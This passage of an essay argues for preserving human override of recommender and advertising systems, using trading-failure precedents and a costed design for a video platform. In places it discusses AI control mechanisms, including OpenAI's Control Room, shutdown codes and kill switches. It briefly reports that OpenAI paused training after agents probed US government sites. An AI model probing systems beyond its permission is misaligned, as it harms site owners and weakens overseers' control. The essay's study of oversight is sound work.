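British regulators start with the services a firm provides rather than with its suppliers. A bank or insurer must identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption there could be before customers or the financial system suffered unacceptable harm. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible circumstances.

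The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a bank uses a supplier's software to check payments for fraud, and would need three months to move to a rival's. A three-month exit plan may be adequate if the bank is leaving by choice. But if the bank has set an impact tolerance of 24 hours for payments and the software fails overnight, it would need a fallback that works by the next day, such as simple rules that let small payments through and staff who check the large ones by hand.

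DORA's phrase "sufficiently tested" leaves a lot of room for judgment. Managers could read through the plan in a meeting, or the bank could run its payments on the replacement for a day, which would cost much more but also reveal much more. A realistic test also carries risks. In October 2011 Knight rehearsed its disaster recovery over a weekend, using test data. One desk's software was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but, as the SEC noted, didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and the Power Peg failure came ten months later.

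### Where the comparison breaks down

Harm from trading usually appears within minutes and can be measured in money. A program could have automatically compared Knight's position with a dollar limit at any moment. No similar figure shows that a feed has become harmful to a teenager. The European Commission's investigators spent two and a half years developing ways to measure TikTok's "rabbit holes", so an alert within five seconds would need a measure that doesn't yet exist.

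Much of the harm from a faulty trading system falls on the firm that runs it. Knight's orders gave some investors worse prices and others better ones, but Knight lost $460 million, so its managers had a strong reason to stop SMARS as soon as they understood what it was doing. A platform's managers may have less reason to use a kill function, because outsiders can bear much of the harm.

A trading firm can also stop and hold its position. The shares it holds may lose value, but the firm can often decide what to do next after it has stopped, and its customers can use another broker. Stopping is harder for firms that other traders rely on to buy and sell, and the EU standard requires every firm to be able to shut down without causing disorder in the market. By contrast, a platform needs a working fallback before it stops its recommender, because the feed has to show users something from the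 first second.

Exchanges also provide a separate check that social media feeds lack. A broker's orders pass through an exchange, usually run by another organisation, which can pause trading even if the broker has not noticed a problem. Meta ranks the posts, runs the app that displays them and runs the auctions for its advertisements. No outside organisation between its software and its users can pause the feed.

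Perhaps the most important difference is that everyone agreed Knight's router was malfunctioning. Facebook's faulty demotion was a comparable accident. But a recommender can also do harm while working as designed, and the people who can switch it off may then not agree that anything has gone wrong.

Advertising engines fall between the two. If a fault made an engine spend an advertiser's $1,000 daily budget every minute, the harm would quickly be measurable in dollars, and an automatic spending limit would work as well as it would have for Knight. But an engine that sells slots to fraudsters can stay within every advertiser's budget and charge the correct price in every auction, so a spending limit would not stop it.

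## Which measures could restore effective override?

Kill functions and spending limits suit a system that malfunctions. But when a recommender or advertising engine does harm while working as designed, someone still has to notice the harm, have the authority to act, accept the losses from stopping and resist the pressure to restart. Eight measures could help, though each deals with only part of the problem.

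| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register of everything that uses the output | Nobody knows who relies on the system | Slower integration |
| Maintained fallback, with drills and a holdout group | The fallback fails when everyone needs it | Some lost revenue, staff and servers |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Managers debate the evidence while the harm continues | False alarms |
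| Authority independent of revenue | The person who can stop the system answers for its income | Salaries and some unnecessary stops |
| Sign-off before restoring the system | Staff or software restart it too soon | Stops that last too long |
| Public log of emergency changes | Protections disappear without anyone outside noticing | Some help to people who manipulate feeds |
| Penalties scaled to the gain from delay | Delay is profitable | Pressure to make rushed changes |
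| Contracts that preserve manual control | Customers can't manage without the automation | Slightly less efficient advertising |

The fallback probably matters most, because it directly reduces the losses from switching the system off, which makes the off-switch more valuable. But even a good fallback only helps if someone has the authority to use it.

### A register of uses

Programs can come to depend on a recommender without its owners knowing, because anyone in the company can read its output. To prevent this, a company could issue each program a key and refuse requests without one. To get a key, a team would have to register how it uses the output, how long it could manage without it, and what its fallback needs. In the imaginary shop, the last entry would have revealed that all five teams were counting on the same analyst.

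OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar central system for AI research, which connects every workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, so that staff can find and stop any of them. This suggests that a large company can keep a complete register of uses within infrastructure it controls. A company would do better to start its register early, because Meta needed several years to catalogue its data after the connections had formed.

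The register could also show whether dependence is growing faster than the company's ability to cope. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, but concede that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure. A company could at least count uses and tested fallbacks. If it goes from 10 uses with 9 tested fallbacks to 40 uses with 20, it has more than doubled its fallbacks, but the number of uses without one has risen from 1 to 20.

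No register of a system's dependents will be complete. An employee can copy a week's predictions into a spreadsheet, and a supplier can hire staff because of a shop's recommendations without ever requesting an access key. The company will find some of these dependents only by turning the system off for a while.

### A fallback in daily use

A permanent holdout group is a small, randomly chosen share of users who always get the fallback. Serving them every day keeps the fallback working, and comparing them with everyone else shows what the recommender adds. A switch-off drill gives the fallback to a much larger group, sometimes everyone, for a few hours or a day. It tests whether the servers can handle the load and whether several teams need the same person at once, which a small holdout can't reveal.

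Suppose a platform with 20 million users puts 1 per cent of them, or 200,000 people, in the holdout. If 5 per cent of them report a bad experience in a given week, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200,000) ≈ 0.1 percentage points

The platform could therefore detect that the recommender had raised the figure from 5.0 to 5.2 per cent. But if the recommender seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each year, or about 200 people across the platform, a holdout of this size would be far too small to reveal it. The platform would need another way to look for rare harms.

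New users would make the best holdout because they don't yet follow accounts they found through the ranked feed. But testing on them could only partly show what would happen if the platform switched ranking off for everyone, since creators would still be writing for the ranked feed.

Netflix's deliberate failures are the best evidence that such tests find faults. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also thinks companies should test whole systems continually, including against failures, and that no important outcome should depend on a single model. McEachran argues that organisations using AI need their own plans for a forced shutdown, so customers might join the drills too.

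If the fallback earns 10 per cent less per user, a holdout that keeps 1 per cent of users on it costs 0.1 per cent of revenue. AI developers have accepted larger overheads for safety. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), although that is a share of computing rather than revenue, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

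Drills can also do harm. Knight Capital's disaster rehearsal led to real losses, and a chronological fallback may show users more posts from untrustworthy sources. Some creators would lose a day's audience during a drill. A platform can limit these risks by starting with a small group, deciding in advance what would end the drill early, and avoiding the weeks before an election.

A holdout should lose the personalised ranking but keep the safety filters, unlike TikTok's control group, which reportedly went without the measures against repetitive videos. People in a holdout still get a service that many would like less, and most won't know why. Letting them leave would be fairer, but if the least satisfied left first, the comparison would become less reliable.

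### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger set before an emergency specifies which measurement matters, what level is too high and what staff must do when the system reaches that level. Without one, managers can always ask for more evidence before acting.

Setting the trigger level involves a trade-off between false alarms and late ones. Suppose a daily measure of harm varies by chance, following a bell curve. A trigger two standard deviations above the normal level would give a false alarm about eight times a year, and one at three standard deviations about once every two years. Requiring two standard deviations on two consecutive days would reduce false alarms to about one every five years, but real alarms would come a day later. In practice, a news story can push the figure up for several days, so false alarms would be more common.

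A company must also decide whether to keep a system running while staff investigate an alert. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's responders pause flagged activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes. Under this rule, a slow investigation stops the company's own work. Recommenders usually keep running during an investigation, so any harm from a delay falls on their users.

Stopping a system is much faster than deciding whether to stop it. OpenAI reports that Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so even a company with strict rules may spend most of its response time deciding. A platform would probably need longer than 30 minutes, because it can't judge a feed from a few actions by one AI agent.

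Some evidence suggests that a company will respect a standard when doing so is inconvenient. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". But nobody outside the company depended on the unreleased model, so holding it back was an easier decision than withdrawing a recommender from millions of users.

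Triggers can give false comfort, because staff will watch the harms on the list and may neglect others. A company under pressure can also raise the threshold, as Citigroup did in 2020, and forget to lower it. Any change to a trigger should therefore expire on a set date, and the officer should remain free to stop the system even when no trigger has gone off.

### Authority that doesn't answer to revenue

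The managers who could stop a recommender are usually responsible for the revenue it brings in. A platform could instead give the decision to an officer who works outside the product, advertising and policy teams and whose pay doesn't depend on growth. That officer would have less reason to discount harm to people outside the company.

The officer would need real authority as well as a title. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a person in an automated decision doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a reviewer must have genuine permission and practical power to act in the time available. An officer who had to ask the growth team for access to the feature flag, or who learned about the harm from a quarterly report, would not meet these requirements.

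Nadella thinks an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down an AI model in the middle of a task, and wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Companies already limit and record the actions of their most powerful employees, and he would treat models the same way. For a recommender, this would mean separating the team that improves the model from the officer who can stop it.

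An officer with no responsibility for revenue might stop the system too readily. Some of that revenue reflects benefits to users, such as films they enjoy and products they want. The company could require the officer to estimate those benefits as well as the harm, and to publish both figures afterwards. Conversely, the company might replace an officer who causes trouble. An officer appointed internally would have limited protection unless the company had to explain a dismissal to a regulator.

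### Making restoration the harder decision

Facebook let its emergency measures end unless someone argued for keeping them. A better default would keep an override in force until someone showed that the conditions for ending it had been met. The software would need a setting that a restart or a successful test query couldn't clear. At least one of the people who sign off on turning the system back on should have no revenue target. EU rules already require a similar decision before a trading algorithm resumes after an automatic shutdown.

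OpenAI adopted a default of this kind when it paused training of its latest models in September 2026. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was its second pause in three months, and it expected to need further pauses. But OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough. A platform could set a more demanding condition by naming the measurement and the level it must reach.

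Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would usefully add two more rules. The company's models would have to accept correction and shutdown, and any breach of the code would count as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Counting breaches as failures addresses the worry that an AI might go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft has described accountability as the bedrock of the AI principles it adopted in 2018, and the draft turns that into rules that someone could check.

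A recommender doesn't resist shutdown, but a company could apply the second rule to its staff. If a team restarted the recommender without permission, the resulting sales wouldn't count towards the team's target. We have no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's code works, even for AI models. The company asked for six weeks of public comments before using it in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is for models developed from 2027.

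Requiring someone to sign off on a restart gives that person a reason to delay, because they will be blamed if the harm returns but probably not if the system stays off a month too long. A deadline can help if it requires a decision without automatically ending the override. After two weeks, for example, a panel would have to restore the system, extend the stop or replace it with a narrower restriction. If the panel didn't decide, the system would stay off and the company would have to explain why.

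### Public logs of emergency changes

With a public log of emergency changes, outsiders could have seen when Facebook's break-glass measures began and ended, and researchers could have accounted for them in their experiments. Each entry would give the change's purpose, its start date, any later adjustments and the reason for ending it. An entry could take a ranking engineer a few minutes to write.

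Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence" and companies to disclose failures quickly. If the same standard applied to managers, nobody could later delete the record of a manager's action or change its date.

A public log of emergency measures can help people who manipulate feeds. If a platform announces that it has started demoting a particular phrase, spammers will choose another. The platform could instead announce the measure at once and publish the details some weeks later. More seriously, managers who know that the public will see every emergency measure may introduce fewer of them. Recording rejected proposals as well would reduce that incentive, though staff might then avoid the log by making their proposals in conversation.

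### Penalties that keep pace with the gain

A company that gains from each day of delay will comply promptly only if delay costs it more than it gains. If it gains g a day and expects to pay the penalty with probability q, the daily penalty must exceed g ÷ q and keep accumulating until the company complies. The Dutch penalty didn't meet the second condition because it was capped. Taiwan's fines, which threatened to exceed Meta's profit there, are better evidence that a large enough penalty works.

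A holdout group could provide the figure for g. Suppose each user of the ranked feed brings in 10 cents a day and each holdout user 9 cents. With 20 million users, the platform gains $200,000 for each day it delays an order to stop ranking. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty must exceed $400,000 a day to deter delay. The platform would gain much less by delaying a narrower order. If an order to make the non-profiled feed easier to find would lead 2 per cent of users to choose it, the gain is only $4,000 a day.

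Using the holdout this way would give the platform a reason to want a good fallback, because the penalty would shrink as the fallback's earnings approached those of the ranked feed. But the platform might also want the fallback to look bad when arguing that a shutdown would be too disruptive. Because these incentives conflict, the earnings figure would be harder to manipulate safely, though a regulator would still need access to the raw data.

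A high penalty could lead engineers to release a faulty change, and it punishes a company that really needs more time. A court could reduce both problems by first asking for a detailed work plan, then starting the penalty on the date by which a competent team should have finished.

### Contracts that preserve manual control

Advertisers who let a platform choose their audiences, placements and budgets may no longer know how to do so themselves. Their contracts could require the platform to keep manual settings working, provide usable records of which audiences and placements succeeded, and give notice before removing a control. There is a precedent in ESMA's advice that firms using bought-in trading algorithms should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

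An advertiser would also have to practise running campaigns manually. Suppose automation brings 13 per cent more purchases for the same money, as Meta reported for Underneat, and the advertiser keeps a tenth of its budget in manual campaigns. It gets 111.7 purchases for every 113 it could have had, a loss of about 1.2 per cent, but its staff keep their skills and can check how many extra purchases the automation still brings.

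Small advertisers can't negotiate with Meta, so they would probably get such terms only if the law required them. The terms would also do little if the platform stopped the whole advertising engine, since even a manual campaign needs an auction. For that case, a contract could fix the price per thousand in advance and promise a refund for any impressions the platform failed to deliver.

### One design for a video platform

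The example of an imaginary video platform shows how most of these measures could fit together. The platform has 20 million daily users and earns $2 million a day from advertisements, or $730 million a year. Twelve internal teams have registered as users of its recommender's output. Its operators worry about sessions in which more than half the videos concern one sensitive theme, such as extreme dieting. These normally make up 0.40 per cent of sessions, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points.

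| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The figure exceeds 0.50 per cent on two consecutive days |
| First response | Staff have four hours to show that the figure is wrong; otherwise engineers allow no more than three videos in a row on the theme |
| Decision-maker | An officer independent of revenue, who must switch off the recommender if the figure still exceeds 0.50 per cent three days later, and may do so sooner |
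| Fallback | New videos from the user's subscriptions, then editors' lists for subjects the user has chosen; safety filters and advertisements stay on |
| Notice to dependents | One hour for the twelve teams; creators and advertisers hear at the moment of the switch |
| Time limit | A panel must restore, extend or narrow the stop within 14 days |
| Conditions for return | Seven days at or below 0.42 per cent in a test on 1 per cent of users, then signatures from the officer and one other person outside the product team |
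| Drills | One day a quarter for 10 per cent of users, and one day a year for everyone |

Suppose the figure is 0.56 per cent on Monday and 0.58 on Tuesday. Staff find no error in the measurement, so engineers limit runs of similar videos. The figure falls only to 0.53 by Friday, because the recommender can satisfy the limit by placing one football video after every three about dieting. The officer switches the recommender off. Over the weekend, engineers find that a recent update gave too much weight to replays. They correct the weighting and test the new version from Monday. A week later the figure is 0.39 per cent, and the recommender returns to everyone in stages over the next two days, before the panel's deadline.

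If the fallback earns 10 per cent less than the recommender, the preparations cost about $3 million a year:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Permanent holdout of 1 per cent of users | $730,000 |
| Four one-day drills for 10 per cent of users | $80,000 |
| One full-day drill for everyone | $200,000 |
| Six staff, including the officer and editors | $1,500,000 |
| Servers and storage for the fallback | $500,000 |
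| **Total** | **$3,010,000** |

The preparations would cost about 0.4 per cent of revenue, more than twice the 0.15 per cent in Meta's guardrail document. With them in place, a 14-day stop would cost $2.8 million in lost advertising and perhaps $500,000 in refunds and repairs, or $3.3 million in all. Without them, the platform might lose 30 per cent of its advertising revenue during the stop and pay $5 million for refunds and repairs, for a total of $13.4 million. On these figures, the preparations pay for themselves if the platform stops the recommender about once every three years.

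Preparations for a shutdown may be worth paying for even if the recommender stops less often. An officer who counts all the harm to outsiders would switch off an unprepared platform's recommender only if leaving it on for two weeks would do more than $13.4 million of harm. With the preparations, that threshold falls to $3.3 million.

The cost depends heavily on how good the fallback is. If the fallback earned 80 per cent less, a fall about as large as the one in Alibaba's experiment, the same programme would cost about $10 million a year, or 1.4 per cent of revenue. A smaller holdout and shorter drills would then make more sense.

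### Misuse of an easy switch

If a conscientious officer can use an off-switch quickly, so can an intruder or a government that wants to silence critics. Turning off recommendations can also favour well-known politicians, whose millions of followers will still see their posts in a chronological feed, over new critics, who may depend on recommendations to find an audience. A government could exploit this by demanding a switch-off in the weeks before an election and calling it a safety measure.

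The design of the switch can limit such abuse. If it can only replace the recommender with a fallback that the platform has already tested and published, whoever controls it can't choose which posts to hide. A list of blocked topics leaves much more room for censorship and is already common. The platform could also let one person stop the recommender for 24 hours but require a second person to extend the stop. It could enter each use in the public log the same day. These rules would still allow a quick shutdown in an emergency but make a long, unexplained one difficult to arrange.

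Attackers who can set off the trigger might not need access to the switch. If the trigger counted user reports, an organised group could shut down a feed by reporting thousands of harmless posts, and the trigger would miss harm in groups whose members never report one another. The imaginary platform avoids both problems by measuring what people watched, though attackers with enough fake accounts could still distort the figure.

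A switch can also fail in ways that help an attacker. OpenAI built Control Room so that models stop producing output if Control Room goes down. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop mainly means the company loses some of its own work. But anyone who could disable such a system could stop all the connected work. A video platform that loses its connection to the switch should use the fallback rather than show a blank page, so that an attacker would gain less.

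Nadella's reasons for treating models as insiders are that they can make mistakes and that attackers can compromise them. Both apply equally to the officer who holds the switch. The platform should therefore check the officer's identity, limit the officer's other powers and keep a record that the officer can't alter.

### Does less integration mean a worse service?

Connecting a recommender to more teams usually makes a company more efficient, and shared models have improved Meta's advertising. If rules discouraged every connection, companies would lose these gains to prepare for a shutdown that might never happen.

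None of the measures requires a company to keep its systems apart, but they make it easier to work out how much each connection costs. In the imaginary shop, connecting the fifth team saved £26,000 a year and raised the cost of a shutdown from £20,000 to £30,000. If the shop expects one shutdown every two years, the extra £10,000 averages £5,000 a year, so the connection is clearly worthwhile. The connection would lose money only if the shop expected about three shutdowns a year or more.

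This calculation leaves out the harm that continues when a manager decides £30,000 is too much to pay. If a manager leaves a harmful recommender on because of the extra £10,000, the harm to customers could far outweigh what the fifth connection saves the shop. The shop might do best to keep the connection and hire a second analyst, so that the teams don't have to wait in one queue.

Competition makes it harder for platforms to fund fallbacks and drills voluntarily. A platform that spends 0.4 per cent of its revenue on them is at a small disadvantage against a rival that spends nothing, and its investors may see no benefit for years. A legal duty on all large platforms would remove most of that disadvantage, as the rules on trading controls do among banks and brokers. The duty would also need to set how often a platform must run a full drill.
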